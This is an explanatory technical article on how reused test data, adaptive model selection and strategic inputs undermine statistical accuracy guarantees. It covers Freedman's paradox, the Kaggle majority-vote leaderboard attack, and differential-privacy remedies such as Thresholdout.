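# How adaptive users, strategic inputs and reused test data break statistical guarantees

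## What a guarantee from test data assumes

A statistical guarantee for a predictive model bounds the gap between its measured and true performance. To get one, developers usually train the model on part of their labelled data and count how often it is right on the rest, which is called the *holdout set* (many papers call it a test set or a validation set). This score estimates the model's *population accuracy*, its accuracy over the whole population of cases from which the data came, which nobody can observe directly. Hoeffding's inequality, published in 1963, gives the estimate's margin of error.

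The practice of testing on held-out data is slightly older than the inequality. In 1959 Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky at Bell Labs designed a scanner and used it to record 1,800 handwritten letters and digits from 50 writers. Woody Bledsoe, at Sandia Labs, then used the characters from 40 of the writers for training and those from the other 10 for testing, and got an error rate of about 60%. Hardt and Recht think this may be the first train-test split in machine learning (*Patterns, predictions, and actions*, 2021).

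Any margin of error on such a figure depends on the assumption that test cases and future inputs are independent draws from one population, and that the model doesn't influence which draws come up. In ordinary use it often does, because developers pick models after seeing scores, users pick inputs after seeing what the model does, and the population sometimes shifts in response to the model's decisions. Much of the work in learning theory is about how much of the guarantee remains in each case, and it starts from one short calculation.

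### One model, then a thousand

Statisticians call data *i.i.d.*, independent and identically distributed, when every data point is a separate draw from one fixed population. Take a model that existed before anyone drew the test data, and give it a 1 for each test case it gets right and a 0 for each it gets wrong. The test score is the average of these numbers. Hoeffding's inequality, which MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* states for sums of any bounded independent variables, becomes for zeros and ones

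$$P\big(|\text{score} - \text{population accuracy}| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2},$$

where n is the number of test cases and ε the margin. For 95% confidence, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve, which gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2n). With n = 10,000 that is the square root of 3.69/20,000, or 0.0136. So the score lies within about 1.4 percentage points of population accuracy, and at most one test set in twenty would put it further off. The kind of model does not enter the formula, nor does the size of the population. Halving the margin takes four times the data.

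The language-model benchmark MMLU has 14,042 multiple-choice questions, according to Moritz Hardt's essay *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, published by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. The formula gives 1.1 points for a test of that size, if the questions are treated as random draws from some population of exam questions, which is a somewhat generous assumption.

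Suppose there are 1,000 models. Each has up to a 5% chance of a score outside its 1.4-point margin, so as many as 50 scores could be expected to fall outside, and the top score may well be one of them. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, mentions the xkcd cartoon in which scientists test enough colours of jelly bean to find one that correlates with acne. The standard fix uses the *union bound*, the rule that the chance of at least one of several bad events is no more than the sum of their separate chances. To keep the total at 5%, each model can have only a 0.05/1,000 chance of falling outside its margin. The margin becomes √(ln(2 × 1,000/0.05) / 2n), which is about 2.3 points with 10,000 test cases. A million models would need only 3.0 points, because the margin grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of models.

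The union bound requires the list of models to be complete before anyone looks at the test data. It holds even if the thousand models' errors are not independent. The models probably share most of their mistakes, in which case the bound is looser than necessary, as *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) argues.

### Where independence enters

The proof in *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) begins by fixing a particular classifier. With the model fixed, its successes and failures on i.i.d. cases are also i.i.d., and the expected proportion of successes equals its population accuracy. If a developer tuned the model on those same cases, neither may hold, because the model may be right about a case only because that case helped to shape it. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) attribute the validity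 of the holdout method entirely to the predictor's independence from the holdout set.

The cases must also be independent of each other, or the effective n may be smaller than the number of cases. Bledsoe's ten test writers supplied 36 characters each, and n = 360 gives a margin of 7 points. But characters from the same writer tend to be legible or illegible together. If each writer's characters were either all read correctly or all misread, the effective n would be 10 and the margin 43 points. The actual margin for his experiment is between these two figures, probably not close to either.

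The guarantee also assumes that the data are identically distributed, meaning that they all come from the same population. MNIST, the best-known set of handwritten digits, was built from American government data in which about two thousand Census Bureau employees wrote the training digits and five hundred high school students wrote the test digits. MNIST's creators shuffled the two sources together and split them again so that training and test data came from one mixed population. Using a test score to predict performance on next month's inputs assumes that those inputs come from the same population as the test data. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't account for a change in the inputs, and a new camera or a change of season is enough to cause one.

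A change of season is unrelated to the model. But when inputs or test data depend on the model's behaviour, the errors may tend in one direction, and this bias may grow as people rely more on the score.

### The feedback loops

The dependence can run along three routes.

In *reuse*, the model comes to depend on the test set. A developer scores a model, changes it in response, and scores it again on the same data. Dwork and colleagues list common forms of reuse: tuning a model's settings, selecting which features it uses, deciding when to stop training, and entering competitions such as ImageNet, where entrants submit many times against one set of images. Hardt remarks in the Max Planck essay that under the rules of statistics, test sets should be locked in a vault, but machine learning researchers put them on the internet. Reuse damages the measurement itself, because the reported score may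 no longer be close to population accuracy.

In *probing and gaming*, the input comes to depend on the model. Ian Goodfellow, in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), describes two ways an attacker can cause this. The attacker can send strange inputs, such as a doctored stop sign, so that the data are no longer identically distributed. Or the attacker can search for a single input the model gets wrong and send it every time, which destroys independence. A model may have a population accuracy of 99%, measured on fresh data (data from the same population that influenced no choice made so far), but after one successful search its error rate on the attacker's traffic is 100%, a figure Goodfellow also gives in *A Research Agenda* (2019). The 99% is still correct for the population, but the attacker no longer sends inputs drawn from it. Gaming is milder and more common. For example, a loan applicant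 who learns that a scoring model favours people with older bank accounts has a reason to keep an old account open, whether or not doing so makes repayment more likely.

*Performative effects* go further, because the population itself depends on the model. *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues, 2021) uses navigation apps as an example. An app collects data from drivers, estimates congestion and sends its users down the emptier roads, which adds traffic to those roads. Suppose it correctly measures a travel time of twenty minutes by the river and thirty through the town, and half the city follows its advice. By the time they arrive, the river road may take forty minutes. The original measurement was sound, and no driver lied or searched for a weakness in the app. The travel time changed because drivers acted on the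 prediction.

### Choosing before and after looking

All of these loops depend on when a choice is made. A choice is *adaptive* if someone makes it after seeing earlier answers, so that it depends on whatever produced those answers. Learning theorists make the same distinction between adversaries. An *oblivious adversary* fixes every input in advance, while an *adaptive adversary* picks each input after seeing the earlier rounds. An oblivious adversary can be arbitrarily hostile and may know the full algorithm, but it gets no feedback.

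How much the feedback is worth shows up in an example from Ben-Eliezer and Yogev's *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling* (2019). Numbers arrive one at a time, and a sampler tosses a biased coin for each to decide whether to keep it. The kept numbers are supposed to represent the stream, in the sense that for every cut-off b, the share of numbers up to b is about the same in the sample as in the stream. Against an opponent who wrote the stream out beforehand, a modest sample does this well. Now let the opponent see each coin toss, and let each new number be larger than everything the sampler has kept and smaller than everything it has passed over. When the stream ends, the sample consists of exactly the smallest numbers in it. If the sampler kept one number in a hundred, some cut-off takes in the entire sample and 1% of the stream. The coin was fair to every number throughout. (The attack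 does need an enormous range of numbers, or the opponent runs out of room between the two groups.)

A similar problem arises when the adaptive party chooses models. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that, for each model fixed in advance, the test score is close to the population accuracy with high probability over the test data. It does not guarantee this for a model chosen using that data. Suppose the labels are coin flips unrelated to the inputs, so every rule has a population accuracy of 50%. A rule written down beforehand will score between 48.6% and 51.4% on 10,000 test cases at least 95% of the time. But someone who opens the test set can copy its labels into a lookup table and submit the table as a model, which will score 100%.

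The theorem still holds for each rule taken separately. The test sets on which a rule's score is far from its true value have a total probability of at most 5%. But these test sets differ from rule to rule, and together they can include every possible test set. Someone who chooses a rule after seeing the test set can then choose one whose score on it is far from the true value.

An *analyst*, meaning whoever queries the holdout set and chooses the next model (a person, a research field, an AI agent), usually sees scores and not labels. Scores reveal much less than labels, but Hardt and Recht show that the number of models the analyst might test still grows quickly. The analyst's first model is fixed. On 10,000 test cases it can get 10,001 different scores, and each might lead the analyst to a different second model. Each of those can again get 10,001 scores. To cover the model tested in round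 ten, the union bound must include every model the analyst might have tested by then, about 10^36, although only ten ever exist. The same calculation as before gives a margin of 6.6 points, compared with 1.7 for ten models listed in advance. After 1,000 adaptive rounds the margin is 68 points, which is too wide to be useful.

The margin of error for k models grows like √(log k / n) if all the models are chosen before any is scored, and like √(k log n / n) if each model may depend on earlier scores. These are worst-case upper bounds, so the actual error can be smaller. But an attack that inflates a score through repeated queries comes within a logarithmic factor of the adaptive bound, so a better proof could tighten that bound by at most that factor. In *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues describe adaptive analysis as a hidden multiple-comparisons problem, because the comparisons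 that count include those the analyst would have made if the data had been different.

Drawing a new test set for every model solves the problem of reuse but requires far more labelled data. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) calculates that 1,000 models at a 2.3-point margin would need ten million labelled cases instead of ten thousand.

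### Exchangeability, VC dimension and regret

Some guarantees need less than i.i.d. data. Data are *exchangeable* when their joint distribution is the same in every order. If two balls are drawn without replacement from an urn of three red and two blue, red then blue has probability 3/5 × 2/4 = 3/10, and blue then red has probability 2/5 × 3/4 = 3/10. The draws are exchangeable but not independent, since a red ball on the first draw makes a second red less likely. All i.i.d. data are exchangeable. Conformal prediction, which attaches sets of plausible answers to a model's predictions, relies only on exchangeability. Drift breaks exchangeability, and so does a user who picks the tenth input after studying the first nine answers, because that input is then chosen differently from the others.

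Another approach still assumes i.i.d. data but uses a bound that covers every rule in some class at once, including whichever rule the analyst later picks. Counting the rules does not work for infinite classes, so the theory measures how flexible the class is. The *VC dimension*, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, rules of the form "yes up to b, no above it" can label the point 3 either yes or no, but none of them labels 3 no and 7 yes. The same problem arises with any two points, so the VC dimension of this class is 1. Lookup tables over an unlimited supply of inputs can produce any labelling of any number of points, so their VC dimension is infinite.

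For a class of VC dimension d, a sample of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε² brings every rule's score within ε of its population accuracy, with probability at least 1 − δ. As Dwork and colleagues note in the holdout paper, a test set that large protects the analyst even when choosing adaptively within the class. But the class must be known beforehand and must not be too rich, and an analyst who is free to try any architecture or trick has not committed to such a class.

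A small VC dimension also does not help when an opponent chooses the inputs adaptively. The cut-offs in Ben-Eliezer and Yogev's stream have VC dimension 1, yet the sample still failed to represent the stream. Alon and colleagues proved that a different measure, the Littlestone dimension, determines which classes a sample can represent against such opponents.

*Regret* is a learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed rule in a class, chosen in hindsight. Suppose a forecaster predicts rain or no rain for 100 days, the class contains only "always rain" and "always dry", and it rains on 30 of the days. "Always dry" makes 30 mistakes, so a forecaster who made 36 has a regret of 6. The definition involves no population or probability, so regret keeps its meaning even when an adversary sets the weather. For some classes, there are learners whose average regret per round shrinks towards zero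 against any adversary. Low regret doesn't imply good predictions, though, because the best fixed rule may itself be poor. If it had rained on 50 of the 100 days, a forecaster with 52 mistakes would have had a regret of only 2 but would have done about as well as someone guessing by coin flip.

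## How repeated testing makes a test score misleading

In 1983 the statistician David Freedman showed how easily an analyst can find structure in noise by using the same data twice. He filled a table of 100 rows and 51 columns with random numbers, so no column was related to any other. He treated one column as the outcome and fitted a linear regression, which predicts the outcome as a weighted sum of the other 50 columns. He then kept the promising variables, dropped the rest, as many researchers do with a long list of variables, and fitted a second regression to the same 100 rows. The second regression appeared to explain the outcome fairly well.

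Freedman repeated this ten times. *Freedman's paradox* (Alexej, 2017) repeated it 1,000 times, keeping each variable whose p-value in the first regression was below 0.25. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least this strong if there is no real relationship.) The first regression's overall p-value averaged 0.50, as expected for noise, but the second's averaged 0.011, far below the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

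About a quarter of the 50 variables pass such a screen, so twelve or thirteen reach the second regression. The F-statistic, which determines the overall p-value, is roughly the average of the variables' squared t-statistics. A t-statistic is an estimated effect divided by its standard error. For noise variables, the average squared t-statistic is about 1. But a noise variable passes the screen only if its t-statistic is above about 1.15 in absolute value, and the squared t-statistics of those that pass average about 2.9. In Alexej's runs, the mean F-statistic rose from 1.05 to 3.28. The standard F-test assumes that the variables were chosen before anyone saw the data.

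A stricter threshold for selecting variables can make their confidence intervals less reliable. Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2010), in *Model selection bias and Freedman’s paradox*, ran a smaller version with 40 rows and 20 noise variables, using stepwise selection, which adds and removes variables one at a time according to their p-values. With a threshold of 0.15, the 95% confidence intervals for the selected variables contained the true value only 41.9% of the time. They note that with a threshold of 0.05 the figure would be 0%, because a variable would be selected only if its interval excluded zero, which is the true value. When they added a variable with a true effect of 0.05, stepwise selection rarely picked it, and its estimated effect when picked averaged 0.168.

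The usual remedy is to test the second regression on rows that were not used in the selection. This works only once, because if the analyst changes the list of variables after seeing the result and tests again on the same held-out rows, those rows have influenced the selection.

### A majority vote of random guesses

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that uses a holdout set the way Freedman used his table. The attack takes place in a contest like those hosted by the company Kaggle, where entrants submit labels for the test cases and get back a single score. Suppose there are n = 10,000 test cases and the yes-or-no labels are again coin flips, so every classifier has a population accuracy of 50%.

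The attacker first submits k lists of random labels. Their scores are close to 50%, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), or half a percentage point. The average distance from 50%, in either direction, is 1/√(2πn), or 0.4 points.

Next the attacker keeps every list that scored above 50% and reverses every answer in the lists that scored below 50%, so a list with 49.7% becomes one with 50.3%. Blum and Hardt's version discards the low-scoring lists, which wastes some information. The k lists now have an average score of 50.4%.

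Each test score leaks a little information about all the labels. If a random list of answers gets 5,040 of 10,000 right, the score doesn't show which ones are right, but each answer is now right with probability 0.504 instead of 0.5.

Finally the attacker adds up the hints by submitting the majority vote of the k lists. On any one test case, the expected number of correct votes is k/2 + k/√(2πn). The votes are independent, since the attacker drew each list separately, so the number of correct votes has a standard deviation of about √k/2. The lead over a tie, measured in standard deviations, is therefore √(2k/πn). As long as k is well below n, the normal curve turns this into

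$$\text{score of the vote} \approx \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}.$$

With k = 1,000, the expected count is 504 correct votes out of 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 16. The lead over 500 is only a quarter of a standard deviation, but it makes the majority right on about 60% of the test cases. Without the reversed lists, the vote would score about 57%. The vote's population accuracy is still 50%, because the attacker's lists are random guesses on fresh data.

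Blum and Hardt prove that the inflation is of order √(k/n) with probability at least 2/3, and that the attack still works when the reported scores are off by up to 1/√n. Kaggle's rounding to five decimal places therefore gave no protection for a test set of any realistic size. Blum and Hardt's own trial used 12,000 labels, of which 4,000 determined the public score. The vote scored well on those but near chance on the other 8,000. By the formula above, 400 submissions would be enough to reach 60% on a test set of 4,000.

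A cruder way to extract labels is to change one answer at a time and see whether the score goes up or down. After about 1,000 submissions, the attacker knows 1,000 labels for certain, guesses the other 9,000 and scores 55%. The vote does better with the same number of submissions because each of its submissions tests all 10,000 labels at once. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017), a paper on exploiting contest scores to recover labels, recommends that organisers judge entrants only on test cases that never contributed to a reported score.

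### Luck and feedback

If the attacker had skipped the vote and reported the best of the 1,000 random lists, the score would have been about 51.6% on average, or 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. This inflation is the ordinary multiple-comparisons problem, and it grows very slowly with the number of lists. The best of a million random lists would score about 52.4%, and reaching 60% by luck alone would take on the order of 10^89 lists, whereas the attacker who uses the vote reaches it with 1,001 submissions.

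The 2.3-point margin from a union bound over 1,000 models covers the random lists, which the attacker drew without knowing the labels, but not the vote, which the attacker built from the lists' scores. There were 2^1000 possible votes, one for each pattern of keeping and reversing the lists, and the test labels determined which one the attacker would submit. A union bound over all 2^1000 gives a margin of 18.7 points. The actual inflation of 10 points is within that margin but more than four times the 2.3-point margin.

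This attack takes surprisingly little adaptivity, since only the last submission depends on feedback. The attacker can write all 1,000 random lists on the first day and wait for all the scores before looking at any. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) make the same point in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* with an example closer to Freedman's. Each of n people has d measurements, all of them noise with a true average of zero. An analyst looks up the d sample averages and combines the measurements into one index, giving each measurement the sign of its sample average. The index's true average is zero, but its expected sample average is √(2d/πn), the same expression as the voter's lead. With 1,000 measurements on 10,000 people that is 0.25, whereas the sample average of a single measurement would typically be off by 0.008.

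A contest would need about a million test cases to keep the vote from inflating the score by more than one percentage point after 1,000 submissions. It would need about 26,000 to apply the same limit to the best of 1,000 random lists.

### Why cross-validation and the bootstrap do not help

Many practitioners first respond to a suspicious score by resampling the data. In *cross-validation*, the developer divides the data into, say, ten parts, trains on nine and tests on the tenth, then repeats this until each part has been used for testing. In the *bootstrap*, the developer draws many new data sets from the original, with replacement, and measures how much the score varies between them.

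Neither splitting the test set nor bootstrapping it would reveal that the vote's score is misleading. If the 10,000 test cases are split into ten parts of 1,000, the vote scores somewhere near 60% on each, because the attacker's feedback came from all ten. The average of these scores is exactly the score on the full set. The bootstrap gives a 95% interval of roughly 59% to 61%, which looks like solid evidence for a figure that is wrong by ten points. Resampling shows how much the score would vary if the same model were tested on slightly different cases, but it doesn't account for how different cases would also have changed the model.

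Blum and Hardt point out that contest organisers can't retrain entrants' models on a different split, because entrants submit labels but not their learning algorithms. They also note that the natural bootstrap estimate of a submission's accuracy is its average accuracy on the test set, which the leaderboard already shows.

A developer who has all the code can do somewhat better by repeating every step of the analysis, including selection, inside each round of cross-validation. In the vote example, each round would use 9,000 cases to decide which lists to reverse, then score the vote on the remaining 1,000, where it would get about 50%. This catches selection done by a program, but it can't rerun the judgment of a person who has already seen results from all the data. It also doesn't protect the next revision if the developer changes the model after seeing the cross-validated score. Dwork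 and colleagues cite experiments in which reuse led to overfitting of cross-validation sets, just as it did with ordinary holdout sets.

### The same channel in ordinary work

Honest developers query holdout sets all the time, even though they wouldn't submit random predictions as this attack does. They use holdout sets to tune a model's settings (its hyperparameters), decide when to stop training, choose among the checkpoints saved during a training run, and try out different prompts for a language model. Dwork and colleagues add choosing the component models for an ensemble, which combines their predictions by averaging or voting. Hardt gives the example of a company that checks every proposed change to a system against one internal benchmark before deploying it.

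Some of these are much more dangerous than others. Picking the best of 50 checkpoints is close to picking the best of 50 random lists, if training never used the holdout set. On 10,000 cases, this would inflate the score by about one point if the checkpoints were equally good and their errors unrelated. In practice the inflation is smaller, because neighbouring checkpoints make mostly the same mistakes. Prompt selection can be worse when a developer scores thirty instructions separately, combines all those that seemed to help, and scores the combined prompt on the same data. Freedman's procedure and the voter's also screen many weak candidates and then test the combined survivors on the data used to choose them.

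Step-by-step improvement also combines small gains, even when the developer intends no attack and does nothing most people would call cheating. Suppose the labels are coin flips again and the developer's ideas are all worthless. Each tweak reverses the model's answers on 100 of the 10,000 test cases, effectively at random, and the developer keeps it if the score goes up and undoes it otherwise. The first few tweaks gain about four correct answers each on average. The gains shrink as the score rises, because a random change then reverses more correct answers. After 1,000 tweaks, the score would be about 58%, nearly as high as the vote's, but population accuracy would still be 50%.

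The example differs from practice in one important way, though, because coin-flip labels leave nothing to learn. If a model is already right on 90% of cases, reversing its answers on 100 random ones lowers the score by 80 correct answers on average, and the developer will almost never keep such a change. Real changes mostly affect borderline cases, and some raise both the score and population accuracy. Developers also get most of their ideas from the training data and other people's work, which limits how much the holdout set can influence their choices. Blum and Hardt suggest that reuse also sometimes does little harm because a developer who uses the holdout set only to check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best learns very little about individual labels.

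So the square-root formula describes how much a holdout set can leak to someone who extracts the information efficiently, and gives little indication of how much a typical team extracts. The early evidence from contests was mixed. Dwork and colleagues wrote that Kaggle's final results on unused data frequently revealed significant overfitting, but Blum and Hardt found little in the 1,785 valid submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality. Settling the question required many contests, and Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues later examined more than a hundred in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*.

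## Adding noise so that a holdout set can be reused

A contest organiser could try adding random noise to the scores to stop the majority vote of random guesses, which scored 60% on coin-flip labels after 1,000 submissions. Noise with a standard deviation of one percentage point would lower the vote's score to about 54.5%, because the attacker would sometimes keep a list that should have been reversed. A standard deviation of five points would lower it to 51%, but scores that noisy are of little use to honest entrants.

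That calculation covers a single attack, but a guarantee has to cover every way an analyst might use the answers, including ways nobody has thought of. In 2014 Dwork and colleagues found that data privacy researchers had already worked out how much noise this takes.

### Outputs that barely depend on any one data point

*Differential privacy* is a property of a randomised procedure, such as a program that reads a data set and returns a noisy average. Let S and S′ be data sets that differ in one data point. A procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set E of possible outputs,

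$$P[A(S) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[A(S') \in E] + \delta.$$

Here ε measures privacy and is no longer a margin of error. The δ, usually tiny, allows for rare outputs that violate the bound on the ratio. If δ is zero, the privacy is called *pure*. Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced differential privacy in 2006 to hide any one person's data from whoever reads the output.

In a test set of 10,000 cases, replacing one case changes a model's score by at most 0.01 percentage points. Adding noise from a Laplace distribution (two exponential curves back to back) with a scale of 0.1 points makes the score private with ε = 0.1, because shifting a Laplace curve by a tenth of its scale changes its height anywhere by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.105. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.14 points, which is small compared with the variation of about half a point between test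 sets.

Privacy limits overfitting because an analyst whose choice of model barely depends on test case 17 can't exploit that case's quirks. Suppose the analyst has seen only private answers. If case 17 were swapped for a fresh case from the same population, then by the definition the analyst would still pick each model with nearly the same probability, but the original case 17 would now be fresh data. So the chosen model's chance of being right on case 17 while it is in the test set is at most e^ε times its chance on fresh data. The same is true of the other 9,999 cases, so the expected test score is at most e^ε times the expected population accuracy. With coin-flip labels and ε = 0.1, no strategy that uses only private answers can score above 55.3% on average. A lookup table of the test labels isn't private for any ε, since changing one label always changes the table.

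Jung, Ligett and colleagues (2019), in *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees*, describe this bound on the average as folklore and credit it to McSherry. Dwork and colleagues added a bound that holds with high probability, which is needed when a long series of answers must all be right.

Statisticians had known since the 1970s that a learning procedure tends not to overfit if its output changes little when one input changes. But the older definitions of this stability failed under adaptive use, because a chain of stable procedures, each chosen based on the previous one's output, could be unstable as a whole. The remedy, according to *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017), is to require that the output's probability distribution be stable. Differential privacy is a requirement of this kind, which gives it two properties that the older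 definitions lack.

One is that privacy survives *post-processing*, meaning that anything computed from a private output, without going back to the data, is at least as private as that output. This includes the analyst's reasoning, even if the analyst is adversarial. So the analyst and the program that answers the queries count as one private procedure, whose output is the next model. Several teams that pool their answers count as one analyst.

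The other is *adaptive composition*. If each answer is private with parameter ε, then m answers together are private with parameter mε, even when each query depends on all earlier answers. A sharper theorem accepts a small extra δ′ and gives

$$\varepsilon' = \sqrt{2m\ln(1/\delta')}\;\varepsilon + m\varepsilon(e^{\varepsilon}-1),$$

because the amounts by which successive answers give the data away partly cancel. With a million test cases and Laplace noise of one point, ε is 0.0001 per answer. After 1,000 answers simple addition gives 0.1, and the sharper theorem with δ′ at one in a million gives 0.017. The square root of m in this formula is the reason that noise allows many more adaptive queries than exact scores do.

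### Max-information

An analyst also learns little from a short output, however the program computed it. Dwork and colleagues, in the holdout paper, bring this idea and privacy under one measure, *max-information*. Before the analysis, every possible data set S has some probability of being the one drawn. An output y changes those probabilities, and max-information is the largest increase, in bits:

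$$k = \log_2 \max_{S,\,y} \frac{P[S \mid y]}{P[S]}.$$

Suppose every model fixed in advance has at most a probability p of getting a misleading score. Then a model chosen after seeing y has at most a probability 2^k p of getting one, because seeing y makes no data set more than 2^k times as likely, including those that give the chosen model a misleading score. An approximate version ignores events of total probability β and adds β to the bound.

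For n i.i.d. data points, a purely private procedure has approximate max-information of at most

$$\left(\frac{\varepsilon^2 n}{2} + \varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{n\ln(2/\beta)}{2}}\right)\log_2 e.$$

With n = 10,000 and both ε and β at 0.01, the bound is 3.1 bits. A 0.1% chance of a misleading score then becomes at most 1.8%. If the data points are not i.i.d., a weaker bound of 144 bits still holds.

A procedure can have a short output without being private, like a program that reveals the one-bit label of case 17, or be private with a long output, like one that prints a noisy score to twenty decimal places. Max-information adds up over successive steps for both kinds, so an analyst can mix them and still have a guarantee. Mutual information, the more familiar measure, is too weak for this purpose. It averages over outputs, so it is small even for a program that publishes the entire test set one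 time in a million.

### Thresholdout

Adding noise to every answer uses up privacy on every query, including those that only confirm what the analyst already knew from the training data. *Thresholdout*, the algorithm in the holdout paper, uses up privacy only when the answer from the training data turns out to be misleading. The analyst may do anything with the training set but can access the holdout set only through Thresholdout. A query is any function that gives each data point a value between 0 and 1, such as 1 if a certain model classifies the point correctly and 0 if not. Thresholdout has a threshold T, a noise scale σ and a budget B, and works as follows.

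1. Before the first query it draws Laplace noise of scale 2σ, adds it to T and keeps the result secret.
2. When a query arrives, it refuses to answer if the budget is gone. Otherwise it computes the query's average on the training set and on the holdout set, and draws new noise of scale 4σ.
3. If the gap between the two averages is no larger than the secret threshold plus the new noise, it returns the training average exactly as it is.
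4. If the gap is larger, it returns the holdout average plus Laplace noise of scale σ, takes one unit off the budget, and draws fresh noise for the threshold.

Suppose T is 4 points. If a model scores 82% on the training set and 81% on the holdout set, the analyst receives 82%, which they could have computed without the holdout set. If it scores 97% and 81%, the analyst receives a noisy holdout score such as 80.9%, and the query uses one unit of the budget.

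In the first case the analyst learns only that the two averages roughly agree. Any number of these confirmations in a row loses no more privacy than one would. Replacing one holdout point moves every gap by at most 1/n, so raising the secret threshold by 1/n would preserve all the confirmations. Because the threshold contains noise of scale 2σ, this shift changes the probability of the whole sequence of confirmations by a factor of at most e^(1/(2σn)). When a gap does exceed the threshold, the noise in the comparison adds another 1/(2σn) to the exponent and the noisy holdout average adds 1/(σn). Each unit of budget therefore adds 2/(σn) to ε, and the whole run is private with ε = 2B/(σn), regardless of the number of queries.

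### The theorem and its constants

Choose a tolerance τ, a failure probability β, a number of queries m and a budget B. The theorem sets T = 3τ/4 and σ = τ/(96 ln(4m/β)). It counts a query as overfitting if the training average is more than τ/2 away from the population average. With probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within τ of the population average for as long as fewer than B queries have overfitted, provided that the holdout set has size

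$$n \ge O\!\left(\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau^2}\right)\cdot \min\left\{B,\ \sqrt{B\,\ln\!\big(\ln(m/\beta)/\tau\big)}\right\}.$$

The first factor is, up to a constant, the sample size needed for m queries fixed in advance. Adaptivity adds only the second factor, which depends almost entirely on how often the analyst overfits. For a given budget, m can therefore grow exponentially with n.

The O notation omits a large constant. With the constant included, the bound that grows linearly in B is 1,536 · B · ln(4m/β)/τ². For a tolerance τ of 0.1, a failure probability β of 0.05, m = 1,000 queries and a budget B of 10, this is about 17.3 million holdout points. The square-root bound is 849 million, and it becomes smaller than the linear bound only when the budget is in the tens of thousands. Using a fresh set for every query would take about 530 points each time, or 530,000 in all, so at these settings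 the guarantee for Thresholdout requires about 33 times as much data as never reusing anything.

The proof requires the largest noise draw to stay under a twelfth of the tolerance, so σ must be below 0.01 percentage points when the tolerance is ten percentage points. Noise that small can hide the influence of one data point only if the holdout set contains millions. The proof is also loose in places. For example, it bounds the probability of a large Laplace draw by the square root of that probability's true value, and correcting that step alone would halve the 17 million.

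But the number of points Thresholdout needs grows much more slowly with the number of queries. The two methods need the same amount of data at about 32,000 queries. For a million queries, with the budget still at 10, Thresholdout needs 28 million points and fresh sets need 875 million.

### An experiment with pure noise

Dwork and colleagues tried the method on a much smaller data set than their theorem requires. They generated 10,000 training points and 10,000 holdout points, each with 10,000 attributes drawn from a normal distribution and a label decided by coin flip. Their simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least one standard deviation from zero in both. The analyst then took up to 500 of these with the strongest training correlations and used a vote among them to predict the label. This screening is much like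 that in Freedman's regressions, with the holdout set as a second check.

With an ordinary holdout set, the classifier built from 500 attributes scored over 63% on both training and holdout data, but its population accuracy was 50%. About 5% of the pure-noise attributes, or roughly 500, pass both screens by luck, and their holdout correlations average 1.5 standard deviations, or 0.015. Together, these 500 small correlations give the classifier's vote a lead of a third of a standard deviation, which produces an accuracy of about 63%.

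When the analyst queried the holdout set through Thresholdout instead, the reported accuracy stayed close to the true accuracy. In a second version of the experiment, Dwork and colleagues shifted 20 of the attributes slightly according to the label, enough for a classifier to be right about 61% of the time. The analyst using Thresholdout still found a good classifier, so the noise had not hidden the real pattern.

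They ran it with a threshold of 0.04 and Gaussian noise, and acknowledge that these settings are gentler than the proof requires. By the theorem's formula, that threshold and 10,000 queries would require more than seven million holdout points, even with a budget of 1. The experiment is therefore evidence that Thresholdout works against one natural way of overfitting, with a holdout set too small for the theorem's guarantee to apply. An analyst who deliberately tried to overfit might have more success against these settings.

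### Tighter analyses

Much of the later work adds noise in the same way but improves the proof. The 2014 paper showed that adding independent noise to every answer lets an efficient program answer k adaptive queries to within a tolerance α using about √k/α^2.5 data points, ignoring logarithms. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) reduced this to √k/α², which is a tenth as many data points when the tolerance is one percentage point. It also extended the guarantee beyond averages, to queries for the best-fitting model and to any statistic that changes by at most 1/n when one of the n data points changes.

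In their proof, Bassily and colleagues imagine a monitor who knows the true population. Suppose a private method has a chance β of producing a misleading query. If it runs on about 1/β separate data sets and the monitor picks the worst query from all the runs, that query will probably be misleading. But the monitor sees the data sets only through private outputs, so the choice is also private, and the swapping argument limits how misleading it can be on average. β must therefore be small, which means a private method whose answers match its own sample very likely matches the population too.

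Jung and colleagues replaced the monitor argument, which has large constants, with a different thought experiment. They suppose that, after the program gives its last answer, the data set is replaced with one drawn from all those that could have led to the same answers, each with its updated probability. The redrawn set is statistically indistinguishable from the original, so the answers must be as accurate for it. But the program gave those answers before the redraw, so they must be close to the average over all the data sets that remain possible. Privacy keeps that average close to the population's, because the answers barely change the probability of any data point.

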